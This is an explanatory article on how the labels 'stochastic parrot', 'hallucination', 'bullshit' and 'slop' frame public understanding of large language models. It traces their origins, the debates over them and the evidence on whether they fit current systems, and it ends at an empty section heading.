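# How loaded names for AI failures affect public understanding and policy: "stochastic parrot", "hallucination", "bullshit" and "slop"

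## What are these labels, and how could a word shape opinion?

"Stochastic parrot", "hallucination", "bullshit" and "slop" are names that researchers, journalists and critics use for artificial intelligence (AI) systems and their failures. Most of the argument over them concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People with very different views of AI worry that some of these names mislead the public, but they disagree about which ones and in which direction.

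"Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who used it to describe a language model as a system that joins word sequences by probability ("stochastic" means governed by chance) without reference to meaning. "Hallucination" is the common name for false or unsupported output that a system presents as fact. "Bullshit", in this debate, usually has the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense: speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. "Slop" is low-quality digital content, usually mass-produced with AI.

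The four labels describe different things, as the US court case *Mata v. Avianca* shows. In that case, which Lin (2026) discusses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lawyers cited precedents that a chatbot had made up. "Hallucination" refers to the invented cases and doesn't apply when the chatbot answers correctly. "Stochastic parrot" describes the system, so it applies even when every cited case is real. "Bullshit" describes indifference to truth, and it also covers correct answers, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth will sometimes say true things. "Slop" refers to a product, such as fifty near-identical web articles about the lawsuit, which might be slop even if each were accurate. If chatbots made fewer errors, "hallucination" would apply less often, but the other three labels would apply about as often as before.

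Even "hallucination" has no single definition. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses one that counts a response as a hallucination if its source material cannot fully verify it, even when parts of it happen to match the facts. A true answer can therefore be a hallucination, which would surprise most people who use the word.

"Hallucination" also differs in tone from the other three labels, which make a system sound like less than it seems. Some critics think "hallucination" makes a system sound better than it is. In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, so the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and has briefly failed to. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review this complaint and add that the word can leave users thinking that a system knows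 the truth and is only momentarily erratic. The division is not perfectly clean, because "bullshit" also borrows from human psychology by implying that the system doesn't care, which is something people do. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports this point from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan, who do not object to metaphor as such and prefer "hallucinate" or "confabulation" to "bullshit".

### How a language model produces text

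An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to shrink a penalty at each step:

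penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The formula does not measure truth. If a popular error and its correction follow the same words equally often in the training text, the model does best by giving them equal probability. This makes "stochastic parrot" and "bullshit" plausible labels. The formula does reward accuracy indirectly, because much text is accurate and a model that has learned some physics will predict a physics textbook better.

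To write an answer, the system picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question can produce different answers. The same procedure produces citations of real court cases and of invented ones. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) objects to "hallucination" mainly because a model that outputs a fictitious citation is producing a likely sequence as usual and isn't misperceiving anything.

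After pretraining, developers train the model on example instructions and good responses, and on signals of which answers human raters prefer. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't be removed like a filter to reveal a neutral model underneath. A finished chatbot still predicts tokens, but its predictions no longer depend only on the text it first learned from.

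Many AI products in 2026 write long intermediate text, which developers call reasoning, before they answer. Many can also use tools. Software around the model reads part of its output as a command, such as a search, a database query or a piece of code to run, and feeds the result back into the next prompt. An "agent" is a system that repeats this loop until it meets a stopping condition. Tools can greatly affect results. Lin cites GeneGPT, a 2024 system that connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

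LaCroix and colleagues describe the same loop as old software designs with an LLM inside and a grander name. Lin describes it as a controller that can make decisions, even though each step is still next-token prediction. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for judging risk, because a wrong command can delete a file without anyone reading it first, while a false sentence in a chat window usually does harm only once somebody believes it.

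### Framing and metaphor

Communication researchers study the effect of wording mostly as "framing". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgment or suggest a remedy, though a frame need not do all four.

Researchers use "framing" for two different things. One is changing the words while the facts stay the same, as when a butcher sells the same mince as "80 percent lean" or "20 percent fat". Entman retells the best-known experiment of this kind, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but 22 percent did when it was described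 as 400 people dying. The other kind of framing emphasizes different facts. For example, a local paper can accurately cover a new housing estate as a story about homes or as one about traffic.

A label for AI doesn't fit neatly into either kind. "200 will live" and "400 will die" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but someone could accept "the model output a false citation" and reject "the model hallucinated a citation" because they think models don't perceive anything. The word "hallucinated" therefore adds a claim. If people react differently to the two sentences about the model, some of the difference may be a reasonable response to that claim, so it matters whether the claim is true.

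A single word can be enough to frame an issue. In *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, a review of framing experiments, McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022) distinguish four levels at which a text can do this: the words for a concept, single assertions, arguments, and the story as a whole. They found that 74.0 percent of framing studies in political communication, and 71.9 percent in health communication, tested frames at the level of the whole message. Much of the evidence on framing therefore comes from whole news stories and may not apply to a single noun.

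The table applies Entman's four functions to the four labels. It is one reading of what each word suggests, and someone who uses the word may mean something else.

| Label | Problem | Cause | Judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stochastic parrot" | A system that seems to understand | Training on word sequences | Overrated | Rely on it less |
| "Hallucination" | An error in one output | An episode inside the machine | Little or none | A technical fix |
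| "Bullshit" | Indifference to truth | The way the system works, or the people who deploy it | Contempt | Check everything |
| "Slop" | A flood of poor content | People and platforms that profit from volume | Disgust | Filter it or refuse it |

Much of what these words imply comes from metaphor, which means describing one thing in terms of another. Lakoff and Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980/2003) that metaphor runs through ordinary thought as well as poetry. For example, people describe argument as war when they talk about attacking a position, defending a claim, or winning and losing. This metaphor emphasizes the fighting in an argument and hides the cooperation, such as the time each side gives the other in trying to be understood. Metaphors also carry implications. If time is money, it is a limited resource that people can waste or budget. But the fit is always partial,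 since nobody can get back an hour they spent, as they sometimes can with money.

Calling an LLM a parrot highlights its dependence on its training text, because a parrot repeats sounds from its surroundings. But a parrot cannot write a working computer program, and a reader would be wrong to infer that an LLM can't either. "Hallucination" implies that the model perceives things, and perhaps that it is ill and could recover.

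Lakoff and Johnson also discuss the common metaphor of words as containers that hold meanings. In this metaphor, a fluent paragraph must have a meaning inside it, and readers may easily conclude that someone put it there. "Stochastic parrot" can be understood as an attempt to prevent that conclusion.

### Five routes from a word to an opinion

In the simplest case, a memorable label can draw attention to one feature by making it easier to recall than the others. Lin points out that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique, covering the scale of the models, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was one part of it. Someone who knows only the phrase has probably heard of that part and not the rest.

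A label can also lead people to conclude things that nobody told them. Lin calls the result a folk theory, an informal explanation that guides how people treat a technology. A typical one starts from the true premise that developers train models to predict the next token, and ends in the false conclusion that a finished product can do nothing harder than finish sentences. LaCroix and colleagues describe a related process, "glosslighting", in which a technical term calls up its familiar human meaning, while experts can retreat to a narrow definition when somebody objects. They say that this can happen without any intent to deceive. Their evidence includes headlines such as "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". Such headlines show that journalists have adopted "hallucinate", but it would take a study of readers to show that the word led anyone to believe that machines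 perceive things.

A word can change a person's attitude without giving them a new belief. "Slop" is more an insult than a description, and someone who hears it can come to like AI a little less without learning anything about how the content was made. This matters if it changes what they do. They might check an AI's answer more carefully, or they might ignore a correct one.

Words can also shift blame. "The chatbot hallucinated" makes the chatbot the subject of the sentence and leaves out the company that released it and the lawyer who didn't check its output. LaCroix and colleagues argue that when people talk about systems as agents rather than tools, failures seem natural and accountability becomes diffuse. "Slop" seems to have the opposite effect, since the word implies that someone published the material.

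Finally, labels can shape the rules that institutions write. Rule-writers need a name for what they regulate, and they may adopt a popular label. The rule then covers whatever the label covers, which is a problem if the label is vague or covers the wrong things. Lin describes a similar case in academic publishing, where the Association for Psychological Science warns authors that LLMs can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats a system as just a text generator, even if it can search the literature and check its claims. That sentence of the policy contains none of the four labels, however, so while it may reflect the idea behind "stochastic parrot", it doesn't show that the association got the idea from the phrase.

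We can learn little about one route from evidence about the others. An experiment showing that a word lowers trust for ten minutes doesn't show whether legislators borrowed the word. A word could also enter a statute without changing any voter's opinion.

### When a label helps and when it distorts

A label helps if it moves people's beliefs about the likelihood of a harm, its severity or who is responsible for it towards the facts. It distorts if it moves them away. Where the belief is a number, the test is easy to write down. If *f* is the true value, *b*₀ the belief before meeting the label and *b*₁ the belief after, the label helps when

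|*b*₁ − *f*| < |*b*₀ − *f*|

Suppose a chatbot invents one citation in ten, so *f* is 0.10, and a student thinks the rate is 0.01. If talk of "hallucinations" raises the student's estimate to 0.08, the word has helped. If it raises the estimate to 0.50, the word has misled the student, even though the estimate moved in the right direction, because the error has grown from 0.09 to 0.40. For a classmate who started at 0.30, any upward push would increase the error. So the same word can help some people and mislead others, depending on what they already believe.

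The same word can also make one belief more accurate while distorting another. "Stochastic parrot" might lower someone's trust in a chatbot's medical answers to a sensible level, but also persuade them that an agent with access to a company's servers can't do much damage. Lin similarly argues that treating LLMs as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

For some harms nobody knows *f*. There is no agreed figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and responsibility isn't a number. In such cases we can still apply a weaker test by checking the reasons people give. If someone dismisses a danger because "it only repeats its training text", that reason is false for a system that runs code, however large or small the danger is. For blame, the relevant facts are who built the system, who chose to use it, and who could have caught the error.

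How widely a word is used doesn't show whether it has shaped opinion. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience, because people interpret what they read through ideas they already hold. A label may also catch on because it suits an opinion that was already common. But Entman also argued that once a term is widely accepted, speakers who use a different one risk seeming less credible or not being understood. "Hallucination" has probably reached that point. LaCroix and colleagues observe that "LLMs hallucinate" now needs no explanation, while anyone who denies it has to explain at length what they mean. This pressure affects which words people use, but they can use a word every day without believing what it implies.

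Writers on both sides make confident claims about how wording affects the public. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that warnings about the models' limits can themselves harm the wider public. Goddu and colleagues, quoted by Freire and colleagues, call it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit LLMs with even part of human knowledge. Both are predictions about readers, and testing them requires comparing people who met the loaded word with similar people who met a plainer one, along with an independent measure of the facts.

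## Where did "stochastic parrot" come from, and does it fit today's systems?

The argument behind "stochastic parrot" is older than the phrase. In 2020 Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They separated the form of language, the marks or sounds that people can observe, from its meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Someone who understands an expression can work out the intent that goes with it. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn meaning, however much text its developers collect.

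They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable, which a clever octopus taps. The octopus knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at spotting statistical patterns that it eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to offer. Weil, who profiled Bender for New York Magazine in 2023, calls the work "the octopus paper".

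The octopus has only two people's messages to learn from, whereas an LLM's training text contains many accounts of bears and sticks. A chatbot today will give fairly sensible advice about both. On Bender and Koller's view, the chatbot is passing on the form of advice from people who knew what a bear was. That may be right, but then we learn more from the story about where meaning comes from than about what a model will be able to write.

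### The 2021 paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made this argument as part of a case against building ever larger language models. Bender's co-authors were Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and Angelina McMillan-Major, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The models had been growing quickly. Google's BERT, described in 2019, had 340 million weights and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion weights and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

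"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the emissions and expense of training large models. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The same research estimated that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing. The paper also discusses who is harmed. People in the Maldives may lose their country to rising seas, and nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

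"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticized the training data as unrepresentative and too big for anyone to check. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of US Reddit users were men. The developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words. This filtered out pornography, but because the list included words such as "twink", it would also have removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other. The paper recommended that developers collect only as much data as they can document.

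The phrase comes late in the paper, in a discussion of why people mistake a model's output for communication. Bender and colleagues argued that readers supply much of the coherence themselves, because they automatically imagine a person behind any text and ask what that person means. They wrote that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent", nor in a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It combines these forms according to how likely one is to follow or accompany another, "without any reference to meaning".

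In a footnote to this passage that has had much less attention than the definition, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that using software to steer a model towards a chosen style or topic does not give it communicative intent. To tell the two apart, the paper suggests asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Most of the harms in the paper come from text that nobody is accountable for. In one of them, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

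### How the phrase became famous

The paper made news before it was published because of a dispute at Google. In November 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru replied with a list of conditions and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet them. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation. He added that the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The two sides broadly agree on what the emails contained but disagree about whether Gebru's conditional offer to leave was a resignation.

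Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. When the paper came out in March, it listed her as its fourth author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether".

Bender keeps a selection of the press coverage on a page called *Stochastic Parrots*. Many of its headlines from December 2020 to the end of 2021 concern Google, Gebru or bias, and only one, in Spanish, contains the phrase. Parrots became common in headlines after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Media*, Bender's longer list of her own appearances, includes New York Magazine's "You Are Not a Parrot" (February 2023) and an interview that La Repubblica headlined, in Italian, "ChatGPT? It's just a parrot" (March 2023). The dispute seems to have made the paper famous before chatbots popularized the phrase.

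Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also helped spread the phrase. A few days after ChatGPT's release he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which Tyson, in *LLM?*, describes as a response to the paper. The joke contains an argument. People also learn language by picking up patterns from others, and they understand what they say, so learning from patterns can't by itself rule out understanding. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers this line of thought by saying that people do reuse each other's phrases, but they do it because the phrases mean something to them and because they want to communicate. This is a reasonable account of how people differ from the 2021 models, but it leaves open how much a system without such intentions could accomplish.

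In January 2024 the American Dialect Society, which studies English in North America, voted "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Two weeks later, the linguist Ben Zimmer wrote about the phrase in *The Wall Street Journal* under the headline "A Name for AI That Sounds a Bit Less Intelligent". By then people were using it for AI in general, mostly to disparage it.

### What Bender says she meant

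Bender returned to the phrase in a May 2026 blog post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, and in a June interview with Gwendolyn Rak for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* summarizes the interview. Bender told Rak that she had meant the phrase only for language models that generate synthetic text, never for all AI, and that she had not meant it as an insult. It describes systems that produce fluent language without understanding it, and the paper it came from also covered the environment, bias, data collection and scale.

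As Bender says, the 2021 paper applied the phrase to language models, not to AI in general. She also avoids calling AI a parrot because she doesn't think "AI" names any one thing. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she points out that people use the term for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and recommend products, and argues that lumping these together is part of the marketing. Mitchell published her own update in 2026, titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The title is consistent with the 2021 paper's narrower use of the phrase, though it sounds like a retraction.

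Some of the drift comes from other people's headlines. In July 2025 the Swiss broadcaster RTS ran an interview under a French headline quoting Bender as saying that AI is a stochastic parrot with no ability to reason. A headline writer may have shortened what she said. But Bender herself has also made stronger claims than the paper did. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that in a November 2024 lecture, she said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions.

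This follows from the 2021 argument if it means that nothing in the system aims at truth, but it is wrong as a statement about accuracy. A Magic 8 Ball's answer doesn't depend on the question, so it would score about 25 percent on a test with four options per question. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a large test of that kind covering school, university and professional subjects. Someone who heard the lecture could easily have concluded that the two were about equally reliable.

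Even sympathetic readers now have trouble saying what the phrase means. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) expresses respect for the paper's authors but increasing disorientation at the gap between their claims and what people say they claimed. Salvaggio defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability. In another post, *on flocks*, Salvaggio reports no longer using the phrase in public because it brings "a hundred AI bros" to explain that models don't work that way, when other metaphors would do. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the LessWrong forum, is less sympathetic. It grants that the paper made a reasonable case about the models of its time, but objects that people still use the phrase loosely after researchers have refuted the specific claims behind it.

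Someone who calls an LLM a stochastic parrot in 2026 may mean that its words don't refer to anything in the world, that it only recombines surface patterns from its training text, or that it can't do hard intellectual work. The paper contains versions of the claims about reference and recombination. It never states the one about hard work, though it comes close with the line that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence on them differs a lot.

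### Do a model's words refer to anything?

A chatbot with tools can check whether a train has left by querying the timetable, or live data on the train's position, and answer correctly. Salvaggio thinks this makes the model more useful without changing much about meaning, because the model receives the timetable as more text and responds with text. One could object that a person who phones the station also gets only words, but the difference is presumably that the person has been on a train and can relate the words to that experience.

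In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on program code, with no access to what the programs do when they run, couldn't learn what the code means. But they granted that real collections of code include unit tests, which pair an input with the output a program should give, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning. That concession matters more now because developers have since made heavy use of this kind of signal. They have a model write a program, run it, and adjust the model's weights according to whether the program passes. The form-only training that Bender and Koller analyzed is therefore only one stage in making a current system. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) likewise says that the label "stochastic parrot" was coined for models that only predicted the next piece of text, and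 that today's models are nothing like them.

The 2021 paper also claimed that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this part hardest to accept, because an entire industry now calibrates that text to an imagined reader, partly through training on human preferences. Salvaggio does agree with the paper that models lack communicative intent, writing that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". Training text is full of people sharing thoughts, and on Salvaggio's view a model can reproduce the structure of that language without intending to communicate anything.

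Whether this is right depends on which theory of meaning you accept, and no test score will settle it. *In defense of stochastic parrots* defends the label on the similar grounds that parrots mimic speech very well without understanding words as people do. When judging how far to rely on a system, it matters more whether its output changes when the facts change, as it does when the system has a live timetable. The point about accountability still holds, because a chatbot with perfect train times can't be held responsible for a missed connection, although the company that runs it can.

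### Do models only recombine surface patterns?

This claim is easier to test if someone can find a task where following familiar patterns leads to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with invented languages. They described each language's rules to a model in ordinary English and gave it no example sentences. The rules called for text unlike anything people write, so a model that relied on surface patterns would tend to give wrong answers. The researchers were testing what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which says that counts of which words occur together, and similar shallow regularities, can explain everything an LLM does. They say people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply this, and they leave aside what it was meant to say in the paper that introduced it.

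They used five models, counting Alibaba's Qwen twice because they ran it with and without its intermediate "thinking" text. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open models OLMo and Llama. Each model produced 50 outputs for each of seven prompts. The Llama model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was the closest of the five to the systems Bender and colleagues wrote about.

A model might repeat odd letter pairs such as "qw" just because they appear in its prompt. To check for this, the researchers asked for an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences, an ordinary English story after a prompt that listed rare letter pairs, and a story in a new language built from those same pairs. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers removed stray text such as introductions.

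| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen (thinking) | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect, and an instruction to use them had a very large one, except on Llama. With the instruction, Llama's median share in the new language was only 0.04 percent, which the researchers couldn't distinguish statistically from its result when the pairs were just listed.

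In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb after every verb and mark it with "-qw". One version of the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to its neighbor. Verbs that appear close together in English are usually related in meaning, so this instruction goes against a strong pattern in the language. With the instruction, all five models added verbs that were less similar in meaning to their neighbors.

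In the hardest tasks, which had answer keys, models translated between two invented systems. In one, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, and the other two endings shift in the same way, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All five models came closer to the key than random strings did. A harder version had about 17 rules, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking turned on had a median of 0.65 and sometimes matched the key exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen did far worse with thinking turned off.

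To check whether the models could have seen the answers before, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

If the claim means only that every output recombines tokens, it can't be false. But the 2021 definition refers to sequences the model has observed, and nobody had written a sentence in these languages before. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions that depend on what the instructions mean. They examined only outputs, so they can't say what the abstractions are, and they don't claim that the models reason or that they understand as people do. They add that models "can act like" stochastic parrots, because performance fell whenever a task removed familiar words and punctuation.

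Llama, the model most like those of 2021, gave the weakest results, so the study refutes the strong hypothesis most clearly for systems that the paper wasn't about. This is a fair defense of the paper, but it doesn't support applying the phrase to a chatbot in 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading systems are now much more capable than any of the five models in the study.

### Can they do hard intellectual work?

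Mathematical results from 2026 offer unusually clear evidence on whether "stochastic parrot" fits today's systems. De Toffoli and Duede list the main events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Hundreds more solutions followed in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

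The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread out. Suppose each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, independently of the rest. The hypothesis is that the real count of primes up to *n* never differs from the count this would predict by much more than the square root of *n*. Up to a million, the prediction is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, a gap of roughly 130. The square root of a million is 1,000. Since 1859, mathematicians had been trying to prove that this holds for every *n*.

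Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The idea behind such checking is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier ones. A statement *B* follows if the list already contains both *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Checking that a list meets this definition takes no insight. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organization behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the result the day after its release.

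It is hard to square this with the idea that correct output is luck. Imagine a system that gets each line right with probability 0.999999, independently of the others. The chance that all 17.4 million lines are right is

0.999999^17,400,000 ≈ 0.00000003

or about one in 36 million. A correct proof of this length needs some way of finding and repairing mistakes, and Lean helps with that because it rejects a step that doesn't follow. So a defender of the label could give much of the credit to the checker. But a checker only accepts or rejects. Something still had to come up with steps that led to a theorem no one had managed to prove in more than 160 years.

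Some of that credit belongs to Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the model over several months and that no one typed "Solve Riemann" and received an answer. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The Navier–Stokes result set off a similar argument over how to divide the credit between people and machines. These are good reasons not to infer from the proof that an LLM can replace a mathematician. But the proof is still evidence against the claim that LLMs can't do hard intellectual work, because a tool that merely shuffled phrases would have been of little use to Alpöge, however well he guided it.

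The proof may leave Bender and Koller's argument largely intact. By Hilbert's definition, a formal proof is only form, a string of symbols that obeys rules, and a machine can verify it without knowing what a prime number is. Proving the Riemann hypothesis can therefore be described as a task that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", just as the 2021 paper allows. But then the phrase "only form" excludes much less than most readers assumed. If it doesn't exclude solving the most famous open problem in mathematics, it is no guide to which jobs or dangers are beyond these systems.

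### Is a proof the same as understanding?

Many mathematicians were still unhappy with the results. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and follow, and that it should give them insight, which the AI proofs so far have not done. By their definition, the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof in the full sense. They admit that the proofs mathematicians write often have gaps and small mistakes, and rely on a good deal of unstated background knowledge. Such a proof is weaker evidence than Alpöge's that a theorem is true, but other mathematicians can learn from it.

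Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose. He first said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such an "unreadable travesty" would be inappropriate. The next week, Landymore reports, he admitted that the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, most of it probably unnecessary. Marcus had already repeated the larger number as a sign that the proof was inelegant. Another mathematician, who says he had worked on the problem for over a decade, rushed out his own proof in under 1,000 pages.

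This complaint is mainly about whether people understand the proof, whereas the parrot label is about whether the model understands anything. A mathematician could write a correct proof that nobody else can follow, and a model could in principle produce a clear one without understanding it. So De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematics is for without supporting the view that LLMs are parrots. They do show that "it proved the Riemann hypothesis" is a weaker reason to credit a model with understanding than it first sounds, because Claude supplied the part of mathematics that a machine can check. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, looks at performance instead, and expects people to remember November 2026 as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

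### The parrots prove a theorem

On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a blog post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The title was a joke at the expense of people who still used the phrase to dismiss LLMs. In the post, Aaronson describes an "age of wonders and terrors" and asks how many more such results will arrive while mathematicians are still working through this one.

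Within hours Aaronson had to add an update saying that "lots of people on social media" had taken the title at face value and were asking how he could use "that demeaning and trivializing term from 2021" for systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He gives no count, and people who get a joke seldom post about it, so we can't tell from this how common the misreading was. But those who misread the title knew the phrase and roughly when it dates from, and they took it as an insult to the models. None of the objections Aaronson mentions concerned carbon emissions, training data or accountability. Bender says she never meant the phrase as an insult, but both Aaronson's joke and the anger of those who missed it depended on people taking it as one.

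## Where did "hallucination" come from, and what does it get wrong?

Unlike "stochastic parrot", "hallucination" has no single inventor. Computer scientists have picked the word several times since the early 1980s, not always with the same meaning. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found two separate traditions in the early papers, one in programs that read text and one in programs that work on images.

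The oldest example Pearson discusses is John Tait's 1982 report on automatic summarizing. Tait described a fault in FRUMP, a program that skimmed news stories for a few expected types of event. It sometimes found one of these events in a text about something else, which Tait called "the hallucination of matches". He thought it would be better for the program to produce nothing and report that it couldn't process the text.

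In image processing, "hallucination" described something programs were designed to do. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis proposed a network for cleaning up images of fingerprints. The network would first learn to turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a stage Mjolsness called "hallucination". He would then modify it to turn a smudged print into a clean one close to the original. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade took a similar approach to faces in "Hallucinating Faces", presented in 2000. A tiny photograph of a face doesn't record the eyelashes, so their algorithm filled in the missing pixels based on what faces usually look like. The result could be useful, but the added eyelashes weren't evidence of what the person's real ones looked like. Researchers in this field used the word for all the added detail, including any that happened to match the real face.

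"Hallucination" became a name for mistakes during the 2010s. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta trace the change through several fields in *AI Hallucinations* (2024). Image-captioning researchers used the word for captions that mentioned objects not in the picture. In machine translation it came to mean a fluent translation that had little to do with the original. Pearson quotes a 2018 paper by researchers working with Google, who warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a translation system. By 2020, people who built summarizing systems were using the word for summaries that didn't match the document.

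Few people outside computer science used this sense of the word until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from other fields before that date. A year later, Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year, according to *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*. Dictionary.com made the same choice and reported a 46 percent rise in searches for the word.

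The New York Times reporter Kevin Roose did not coin the term, though he sometimes gets the credit. In August 2023 AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, passed on the claim that it came from his article of 16 February that year, about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. But in that article Roose wrote that the models are prone to "what A.I. researchers call 'hallucination'", and explained that this meant making up facts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, holds a copy of the article.

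Ben Zimmer, the linguist who also wrote about "stochastic parrot", traced "hallucination" to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and to the 2018 translation paper, but Tait and Mjolsness were using the word decades before companies sold chatbots. Pearson thought it worth checking whether AI companies had invented it as a flattering name for their products' failures, because the suspicion was so satisfying. They may benefit from the word today, but they didn't invent it for that purpose.

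### What counts as a hallucination?

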